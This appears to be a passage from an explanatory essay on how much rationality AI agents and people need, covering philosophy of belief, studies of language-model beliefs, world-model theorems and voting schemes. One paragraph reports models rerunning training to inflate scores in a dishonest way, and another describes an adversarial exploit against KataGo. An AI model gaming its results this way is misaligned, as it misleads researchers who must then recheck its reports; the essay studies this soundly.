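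Other recent tests also found models weaker where nobody can check success automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws this contrast from two case studies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

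### Missing skill or irrationality?

Someone who can't play the piano isn't irrational, and a person or machine that judges badly may also just lack a skill. One way to tell irrationality from a missing skill is to look for avoidable loss, which is loss the agent could have prevented by using a better procedure.

Most people can solve the puzzle about Anne when they know they have to consider both possibilities. Those who fail only because nothing prompted them to do this had the skill and didn't use it, so their error was avoidable. It is less clear whether errors on the virus question are avoidable. Someone who has never learnt about background rates knows no better procedure, so her error is avoidable only if she could reasonably have learnt the rule or looked it up. Stanovich counts missing mindware as a source of irrationality, but some of it is ordinary ignorance.

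In a single game, KataGo's mistake looks like a gap in skill. It had not learnt to judge these rings correctly, and even a very long search often missed the danger. Repeated losses are harder to excuse, because a human player who kept losing large rings would soon start to watch for the trick, while KataGo's network stayed the same from one game to the next. Russell and Subramanian hold the hardware fixed and let the program vary. By that standard, much of this loss was probably avoidable, because a program that learnt from its defeats could have done better on similar hardware.

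How much the weakness hurts KataGo depends on its opponents. KataGo lost nearly every game against the attacker. But as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody else had exploited the weakness in the years since KataGo's release, so it had hardly affected KataGo's results in ordinary play. An agent can have a very good record and still be badly irrational in situations that seldom arise, and an opponent can create those situations constantly.

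Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed to match the human training method because they lacked skill, since nobody has shown that either had a better way to invent one. Fable 5.1's decision to give up may be a clearer case of poor judgement. If it remembered that the method had worked for the method's inventors, its failed experiments were a good reason to suspect a mistake in its own code. But it might not have been able to find the mistake.

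Whether the repeated training runs were irrational depends on what the models were trying to achieve. If a model's goal was to find a useful method, it wasted computing time on extra runs that it knew proved nothing, when it could have tried other ideas. If its goal was a high score, the extra runs were an effective way to get one, so its behaviour was dishonest but not irrational. Owen and Bye could not tell how far the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. In each case, the researchers had to check all the results themselves.

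## The least rationality needed to have beliefs

An agent can act irrationally only if it has beliefs and goals that its actions can conflict with. A stone that rolls into a river has not made a mistake, because it has neither. If an agent behaved chaotically enough, we might have no grounds for saying that it believed or wanted anything, and calling it irrational would make no more sense than calling the stone irrational. Some philosophers have therefore argued that anything with beliefs must be at least partly rational, which would limit how irrational an agent can be.

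### Predicting others by assuming they make sense

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) argues that treating something as a believer means assuming that it is rational. His example is a mouse that can see a cat at the left mousehole and cheese at the right one. We predict that it will go for the cheese because we suppose it believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. These beliefs yield a prediction only if we also suppose that the mouse puts them together. A mouse that held both beliefs but drew no conclusion from them might just as well go left.

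Dennett applies the same reasoning to chess programs. Even in 1971, the best ones were too complicated for their designers to predict by tracing through the code. An opponent did better by working out the most sensible move and expecting the program to make it. Dennett claims that attributing beliefs to such a program is the only practical way to predict it, but he does not insist that it really has them.

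Donald Davidson, another philosopher, put more weight on consistency. Jackman quotes his claim that nothing a person could say or do would justify attributing an obviously contradictory belief to them. Davidson also doubted that we could make sense of someone who preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. Cherniak replies that people often have preferences like these, and that inconsistent preferences are sometimes the best explanation of what they say and do.

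Dennett accepts that no actual creature is perfectly rational, but he doubts that anyone could choose a lower standard without being arbitrary. He imagines poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that they play ordinary chess badly, not that they play a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. In the same way, Dennett thinks, the standard for belief is perfect rationality, and people fall short of it. To describe exactly how they fall short, we have to stop talking about beliefs and describe how people are built.

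The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that there must be a lower limit somewhere, because two people who push the pieces around at random are not playing chess, even badly.

### Between no rationality and perfect rationality

Cherniak looks for the lower limit by ruling out both extremes. At one extreme is the theory that people believe whatever they would agree to when asked. This theory requires no rationality. Under this theory, someone could agree that the house is on fire and that fire kills, go on reading, and still count as believing both. If the theory were true, we could not use people's beliefs to predict anything they would do except what they would say.

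We predict what people will do from their beliefs all the time. In one of Cherniak's examples, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. The trick works because the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and acts accordingly.

At the other extreme, a believer would have to take every action that, by her own beliefs, would help satisfy her desires. She would then need to make every inference that might help her choose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Cherniak was writing, many mathematicians had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the accepted axioms of number theory. Nobody concluded from their failure to find out that they did not believe the axioms. More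 computing power would not solve the general problem, as Cherniak's example of checking 140 beliefs for consistency showed.

If belief required no rationality, we could not predict anyone from their beliefs. If it required perfect rationality, no finite creature would have beliefs, and we could not predict anyone that way either. Since we do make such predictions, Cherniak concludes that belief requires some rationality but less than perfection. He applies this to action, inference and consistency:

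| | A believer must | A believer need not |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Attempt some of the actions that its beliefs and desires favour | Attempt all of them |
| Inference | Make some of the sound inferences that it has reason to think useful | Make all of them |
| Consistency | Remove some of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs | Remove all of them |

The requirement on action is too weak by itself. Suppose a creature always picks at random among four actions, only one of which suits any given set of beliefs and desires. It will choose suitably about 25% of the time, whatever beliefs we attribute to it. Cherniak therefore adds that a believer must not attempt too many unsuitable actions. The random creature fails this test because about 75% of its actions are unsuitable.

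In his example of inference, a man supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is below the dam and would drown. He wants to live, but if he cannot conclude that the dam will break, these beliefs will never make him run. One such lapse would not count against his having the beliefs, but if he never drew any useful conclusion from anything, we would have no reason to say that he had them.

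The man must choose inferences worth making as well as reason validly. Someone who deduced from "it is raining" only "it is raining and it is raining", and so on forever, would never make an error of logic, but he would not have beliefs by Cherniak's standard. Consistency matters for the same practical reason. If the man might at any time also believe that the dam will hold, we could not tell which belief he would act on.

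### What sets the pass mark

Cherniak's conditions require "some" inferences, and Dennett's challenge was to say which. Cherniak answers that this depends on the creature's psychology. People find some inferences much easier than others. Nearly everyone can go from "if it rains, the dam will break" to "if the dam hasn't broken, it hasn't rained", but most people can't make some of the harder inferences in formal logic. Missing an easy inference counts more against having the beliefs than missing a hard one, and missing one that would take longer than the remaining life of the universe doesn't count at all.

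The structure of memory matters too. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) uses a model in which people can think about only around six items at a time and keep everything else in a long-term store, arranged by topic. They can draw a conclusion from two beliefs only when they have both in mind at once. This explains how a man can look into a petrol tank with a lit match to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match is burning, but because he wants light, he thinks of the match as a source of light and not as a way to start fires.

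Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds caused clear spots in their bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot meant no bacteria were growing there. They seem to have remembered the first fact as a nuisance of laboratory work and the second as theory, and they did not consider that moulds might release something that stopped bacteria. We can explain this without doubting that they held both beliefs. It would be much harder to explain someone who had both facts in mind and still couldn't connect them.

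The least rationality needed to have beliefs may therefore differ between agents. The man with the match could have had the relevant beliefs and failed to bring one to mind. A machine that could use everything it knew at every moment would not have that excuse, so the same lapse would be stronger evidence that it lacked one of the beliefs.

No exact number of inferences separates creatures that have beliefs from those that don't. A creature can lack almost any one of the relevant abilities and still have beliefs, except perhaps the ability to make a few very obvious inferences, but it cannot lack all of them. Two creatures might both have beliefs while sharing few of these abilities. Cherniak defends this vagueness by pointing out that imprecise claims are often the ones we need. For example, we can warn a guest not to sit on a fragile antique chair without measuring how much weight it will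 bear.

This is only a partial answer to Dennett. We can use psychology to predict which lapses a creature will have, but not to settle how many it could have and still have beliefs. Psychology also helps most with people, because we already know how they go wrong. With an unfamiliar machine, we have to work out what it believes and how it errs at the same time. Many combinations of beliefs and errors may fit the same behaviour, much as Mindermann and Armstrong proved for goals.

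Cherniak also separates the rationality an agent needs in order to have beliefs from the rationality it ought to have. It ought to make every inference that it can make and that is useful by its own standards, which is far more than the minimum. An agent can therefore have beliefs and still be badly irrational, because it misses many useful inferences that it could have made.

### Inferences that take no effort

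Attempts to make Cherniak's minimum more precise can end up requiring perfect rationality. Suppose we require believers to believe the direct consequences of whatever they believe. They would then have to believe the direct consequences of those consequences, and so on. A long enough chain of these easy steps can lead to a theorem that nobody could see at a glance, and believers would have to believe that too.

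Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* avoids this problem by requiring only inferences that take no effort, since any number of effortless steps is still effortless. For example, someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped already believes that tigers are striped. But the problem returns in the many theories that treat logically equivalent statements as the same belief. Suppose Joe believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. This is logically equivalent to saying that the box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each and that it holds 156 eggs. If the two statements express one belief, Joe already believes that there are 156 eggs, although he has not done the multiplication.

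Hoek's solution is to treat each belief as an answer to a particular question. Equivalent statements can answer different questions, so they need not be the same belief. Someone who believes that it is 8.30 pm also believes that it is evening, because asking what time it is includes asking whether it is evening. Other inferences require the believer to ask a new question. In another of Hoek's examples, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday. His diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, so he concludes that he is free. His beliefs contradict each other because he has not yet asked the question that would connect them.

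On this account, an inference can be hard because the right question doesn't occur to the person, because the question is too big to work through, or because the person lacks the concepts to ask it. King William believed that he could avoid war with France, but he had no belief about avoiding nuclear war, because he had no concept of it.

Hoek claims that his theory draws a sharp line between minimal rationality and irrationality, whereas earlier theories left the line vague or arbitrary. The line is sharp in principle, but to apply it we would have to know which questions an agent's beliefs answer, and that will often be unclear from its behaviour.

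### Believers who reason badly

Stich (1985) argues in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that ordinary talk of belief does not presuppose full rationality. He draws on experiments by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. In one version, people see four envelopes showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. They are asked which envelopes they need to turn over to test the rule that any envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only an envelope with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule.

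In one group of 128 university students, only five solved a problem of this kind. Most people choose the item corresponding to the vowel, alone or with the one corresponding to the even number. Some saw that an item they had not chosen broke the rule, and still insisted they had been right not to choose it. They understood the question and clearly believed their answer, so Stich sees nothing incoherent in saying they had beliefs and reasoned badly.

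This is a convincing objection to the idea that believers must be perfectly rational. But it does little to weaken Cherniak's view, as Smithies, Lennon and Samuels explain about a similar position in *Delusions and Madmen*. People who fail this puzzle reason well about many other things. In one experiment with a more realistic rule, about whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly.

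Stich also disputes Dennett's view that natural selection will produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. His counterexample comes from experiments in which rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode they avoided that flavour, even when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with food. If so, this way of learning usually leads rats to a false belief, if they have beliefs at all. It could still help them survive, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but may die from eating a poisonous one.

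In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) tries to keep much of Dennett's theory without its ideal of rationality. He suggests that we instead attribute beliefs to creatures that are similar to ourselves in relevant ways. We can easily describe the students' mistakes in terms of belief because we can imagine making them. Similarity probably explains a good deal about how people talk, but as a test for machines it would give too much weight to resemblance. GPT-4's failures on the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters would count heavily against its having beliefs just because no person would fail in that way, while an equally serious human error would hardly count.

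Consistency may also matter less than Davidson thought. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a community whose moral code leads people to believe whatever anyone tells them. They end up with contradictory beliefs on many subjects, but we can understand them because we know how they came to hold those beliefs. Predicting their actions would be harder. If one neighbour has told a man that the dam will break and another that it will hold, we can't work out from his moral code whether he will run.

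### Is there any minimum at all?

Smithies and colleagues go further than Stich and deny that having beliefs requires any minimum level of rationality. They begin with real delusions. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative, and people with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. These delusions do not refute Cherniak, because the patients still reason to some extent. One man with Cotard delusion, while visiting South Africa, reasoned that since he was dead and it was hot, he must be in hell.

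Smithies and colleagues then imagine more and more extreme cases, ending with a community of aliens whose beliefs have none of the usual rational connections with evidence, inference or action. Each case differs from the one before only by degree, so they think any cut-off between the real patients and the aliens would be arbitrary. They hold that we also know our beliefs from the inside, as feelings of conviction, and that the aliens could have such feelings.

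The lack of a natural cut-off is weak evidence that there is no threshold. Red shades gradually into orange, but some things are definitely not red. The appeal to conviction matters more because it exposes a gap in Cherniak's argument. Cherniak shows that beliefs must be connected with action to help us predict what a creature will do, but not that an unpredictable creature can't have beliefs. If feelings of conviction are enough for belief, there may be no minimum level of rationality for having beliefs. Nobody can yet check whether a language model has such feelings, but researchers can check whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict its answers.

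### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they treat as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas.

In the first area, the models read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

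Each model gave 16 answers about every case: one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, a model might have to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease. In the matching bet, it would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In the matching cost problem, missing a case was four times as bad as screening someone unnecessarily. The threshold for acting is 20% in all three versions.

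If z is the model's degree of belief, Smolin and Wilder assume that its chance P of choosing to act in a given version follows this formula:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The numbers α and β depend on the version of the question but not on the case. Together they set the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose that point is 20%. If β is 4, the model acts about 4% of the time when its degree of belief is 10%, and 98% of the time when it is 40%. If β is 1, the figures are 31% and 73%, so its behaviour depends much less on its degree of belief.

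Smolin and Wilder estimated each z from the model's probability and ratings and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored lower. Giving each case a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

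For the best models, the probability that a model stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. The formula also worked well for these models on kinds of decisions and in areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. It would not have done so if the models' decisions came from unrelated habits.

Weaker models were less consistent across the matched versions. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Someone who dislikes risk might do the same, so this is not necessarily an error. Smolin and Wilder think even these models have something like degrees of belief, but do not turn them into numbers and decisions in a uniform way. The strongest model was largely free of such effects.

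A model can also reach different beliefs about the same case at different times. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It may therefore be more accurate to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

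These results support Cherniak's approach because they show that an observer can predict capable models' decisions from something that works like a belief, even though the models are not perfectly consistent. The results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, someone could accept all the results and still deny that the models really believe anything.

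### Walking into a reported wall

A model that acts over many steps may have more chances to act against its beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it always had the information it needed. The main analysis covered 3,194 decisions.

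The team estimated the model's beliefs by training small programs to read its position, and whether it had the key, from the numbers inside its network. They estimated its preferences from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from its estimated beliefs and preferences. Suppose the model seems 90% sure it is on a square where going right is worth 2 and going left nothing, and 10% sure it is on one where those values are reversed. Going right has an expected value of 1.8 and going left 0.2, so if it goes left, the gap is 1.6.

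The average gap was 0.467 when the team forced the model to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs, but the measurement is not very reliable. The estimated preferences correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The programs were also worse at reading the model's position after reasoning. A vaguer estimate of position tends to shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many possible squares makes the four moves look more alike.

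The model's own reports provide more direct evidence. In three cases the team examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The team also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six of the model's reports about the current situation remained correct.

When the team added a claim to the model's reasoning that its second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move. Even when it had been at least 95% sure of its original choice, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

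The model may still have believed that the wall was there. The team asked about walls in separate runs, and the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to the wall. When choosing a move, the model may have been like the man with the match, who knew that flames ignite petrol but wasn't thinking about it. Three collisions are compatible with belief by Cherniak's standard. If the model had ignored walls in most of its moves, we would have much less reason to say that it believed they were there.

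### How low the threshold is

Cherniak's threshold is very low. Dennett's mouse would probably pass, and so would the students who failed Wason's puzzle and the man who thought he was in hell. If predictable behaviour is what matters, the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study seem to pass too, at least for the decisions they faced. A creature that acted at random would fail, as would one that never drew a useful conclusion.

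Cherniak's conditions don't require beliefs to be accurate, and he leaves open whether a believer must be able to learn from experience. Even the equal-sequence agent meets all his conditions, because it draws the right conclusions from its beliefs, never contradicts itself, and acts on what it believes.

An agent that learns nothing can achieve its goals only where its original beliefs happen to be right. Even a spreadsheet could do well on Smolin and Wilder's kidney cases if it calculated each patient's risk from age and weight and applied every decision rule to that risk. Its answers about each patient would all fit a single degree of belief, but it couldn't do anything beyond these calculations.

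## The least rationality needed to solve problems of many kinds

A spreadsheet that calculates kidney risks can behave as if it had beliefs, but it can't learn a game, plan a journey or repair a pump. Nobody has proved how much rationality an agent would need to do all of these. There are partial results on what a learner must assume, what a capable agent must know, and how far checking can make up for mistakes.

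### What a lower bound would have to state

A lower bound on rationality would be a claim that no agent whose irrationality exceeds a certain level can succeed at a certain class of tasks. Proving it would require a measure of irrationality, a class of tasks with a standard of success, and a specific value for that level.

We have to measure irrationality by something other than failure at the tasks in question, or very irrational agents would fail by definition. Incoherence is a suitable measure because researchers can check whether an agent's beliefs are consistent without watching it work. People often break the rules of probability and still run hospitals and design aircraft, so if some level of incoherence makes such work impossible, it must be higher than theirs.

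The minimum depends just as much on which tasks we choose. Adding tasks can raise it but never lower it, because an agent that can do every task in a set can also do every task in any smaller set within it. If we include every possible task, no agent can do them all, however rational it is.

### No free lunch

Suppose a forager finds three unfamiliar kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible combinations. The forager learns whether the first two kinds are edible and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two turn out to be, two combinations remain, and the third kind is edible in one and poisonous in the other. Any rule for predicting it is therefore right in exactly four of the eight combinations, so expecting the third kind to resemble the first two works no better than expecting the opposite.

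The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning in general. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996. If we average over every possible way of labelling the cases a learner hasn't seen, every learner is only as accurate as random guessing. A learner can do better only if it has an inductive bias that suits the problems it meets.

The equal-sequence agent likewise gave every combination of coin flips the same weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems are far from evenly spread, because they share a great deal of structure. A counting argument shows that such structure is rare among all possible sequences. Of all sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ can come from a program more than 100 bits shorter than the sequence. Almost all the rest have no pattern worth finding. When the data do have a short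 description, a general preference for simple patterns is enough to learn from them, so one learner can succeed on many kinds of real problem.

The theorems therefore show that a general problem-solver needs a suitable inductive bias, but not how suitable it has to be. The agent that gave a two-headed coin a probability of one in a million needed only 20 heads to think it as likely as a fair one. If it had started at one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have needed 1,000 heads. Either agent would eventually identify a two-headed coin, but whether it would do so soon enough depends on how long it has and how much harm its mistakes do in the meantime.

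### What capable agents must know

Another group of theorems assumes that an agent succeeds and derives what it must know. They concern world models, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as surprisingly ambiguous. Here it means information that could be used to predict how an environment behaves.

The theorems measure success by regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected result. Regret is a stricter standard than avoidable loss because it compares the agent with one that already knows how its environment works.

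Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that must adapt to changes in their environment. Suppose an agent guesses whether each part made by a machine is faulty, and a lamp comes on more often for faulty parts. Then someone jams the lamp on. An agent that knows about the change must stop relying on the lamp to keep performing well. If the lamp caused the faults, jamming it on would be a reason to expect more of them. An agent that adapts correctly therefore treats the lamp as an effect of faults.

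The same method can recover numbers. With the lamp covered, the agent earns a point for each correct guess. We replace a share m of the parts with faulty ones, tell the agent what m is, and raise m slowly from zero. If the machine's own fault rate is q, the chance that a part is faulty is m + (1 − m)q. The best guess changes from "sound" to "faulty" when this chance reaches one half. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, q must be 0.2, and an observer can work this out without seeing inside the agent.

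Richens and Everitt prove that this works for whole networks of causes. If an agent makes the best choice under every mixture of such changes, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its results. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine these only approximately, with an error roughly proportional to the regret, and may not reveal weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

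The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines how good the decision was. Guessing whether a machine part is faulty fits this assumption, but repairing it doesn't. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments. In the exceptions, the numbers happen to balance so exactly that some cause never affects the best choice. For example, an agent that cares only about the average result can ignore a cause that changes how widely results vary but not their average.

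### Long tasks and a door that sometimes opens

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that actions have no effect on the environment. The agent moves between a finite number of states, always observes its current state, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The environment's rules never change. The agent receives goals made of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then return to the charger", and some goals offer a choice between two or more sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if it achieves every goal of depth n or less at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

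To see how the proof works, imagine a robot with a button that opens a door with an unknown probability P. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left first, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most r times. Or it can turn right first, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than r times. The robot has to commit itself before the first press. If P is 0.7, its chances are:

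| r | Turn left: door opens at most r times | Turn right: door opens more than r times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A robot that chooses well switches from right to left when r reaches 7. Someone who sees the switch can infer that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more presses narrow the range. A robot with a failure rate of 10% can choose wrongly only when the two chances are nearly equal, with the better one no higher than about 53%, so an observer can still roughly estimate P from its switch. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

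Richens and colleagues prove that the error of this reconstructed model, P̂, satisfies:

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | n = 51 | n = 501 | n = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on long enough tasks must still be quite accurate about its environment. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't have to be. To open one of two doors on the first try, it has to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind don't narrow down the probabilities at all.

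The original proof covers only agents that never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The limit cannot be higher because a robot that tossed a coin to decide between left and right would succeed half the time whatever P was. That is at least half as often as the best robot, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

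### What the theorems leave open

These results are the closest anyone has come to proving a lower bound on the rationality needed. For goals of a given depth, the formula gives the greatest inaccuracy about the environment that an agent can have and still succeed at a given rate. But an agent within that limit can still be very irrational.

Rare events are one example. Suppose pressing the button has a 1% chance of wrecking the machine, and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 51. The formula allows an error of 2.1 percentage points, so the agent might act as if the danger didn't exist. Richens and colleagues point out that agents that sometimes fail, or that only handle goals of limited depth, may not need to learn about unlikely events. If those events do the most damage, one of them could still ruin an agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

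The result also concerns what someone could infer from the agent's choices, which may differ from what the agent would report or use in planning. An agent might act as though the door opened 70% of the time but state a probability of 20% when asked. The theorem doesn't limit wasted computing power either. An agent could use a thousand times more than it needed to reach the right choices and still satisfy the same formula.

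The conditions are also strict, because the failure rate has to hold for every goal in the set, including the ones the agent handles worst. KataGo lost nearly every game against the attacker that used large rings of stones, so a guarantee that covered those games would have to allow a failure rate close to 1, however well KataGo played against everyone else. Richens and colleagues tested agents that break this condition. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and a model that is accurate on average can still be seriously wrong about one part of its environment.

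One could fairly object that the theorem's conclusion is built into its choice of goals. "Will the door open more than seven times in ten?" is practically a question about P, so an agent that answers a series of such questions correctly must have information about P. But Richens and colleagues need only a small set of these goals, and they think many other sets of tasks would also work. How much an agent needs to know about P for ordinary work depends on how often the work involves finely balanced choices. For example, a courier who always takes the same reliable road doesn't need to estimate how reliable the other roads are.

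### How voting lowers the bar

An agent's own reliability matters less if something catches its mistakes. Consider a task of 1,000 steps in which a single wrong step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Now let several copies of the agent work on each step and take the majority's answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about three times in 10,000. If the copies' errors are independent, the chances of finishing are:

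| Copies voting on each step | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 74% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 71% |

Voting removes noise but not bias. Suppose the copies all make the same mistake on one step in a thousand because they share a false belief. More votes won't correct the mistake, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps can't rise above 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Voting makes matters worse when the right answer is in the minority. If each copy chooses between two answers and is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

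Whether language models' errors are independent enough for voting to help depends on where the votes come from. Asking one model several times can help a lot, because its reasoning often goes wrong in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Different models, however, often share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement is a sign of shared errors, though some of the majority's shortfall may come from letting weaker models vote.

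Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more of their errors when they are more accurate, and when they come from the same developer or have the same basic design. Choosing more varied voters helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more varied groups of models gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. But the varied groups also gave slightly fewer right answers on that exam, because they failed to reach a majority more often.

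### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models of the time usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed almost completely beyond that.

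The team gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the position it would lead to. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability:

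$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With p at 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1. A lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four 99%. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote in the lead. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than that, with roughly one wrong move in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

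Some positions were harder for the model than others, which could have led several votes to the same wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and that badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. They discarded both kinds of answer and asked the model again, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

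This shows that a very reliable system can consist of fairly unreliable parts. But the team had supplied much of what the task required. They knew how to split it into steps and gave the model the strategy. On nearly every step, the right answer was also by far the most common one. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. Someone deciding whether to close a factory has no agreed list of steps, and a model that misjudges the main issue may misjudge it in every vote.

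### Many attempts and a reliable check

A vote works only if the right answer is common, but if someone can recognise a right answer, it only has to turn up once. An agent that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The failed attempts take time but do no other harm, as long as whoever checks the answers catches them.

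An agent that is right less often needs a more accurate checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of the agent's answers are right, about 67% of the accepted answers will be right. If only 0.1% are right, that figure falls to about 9%.

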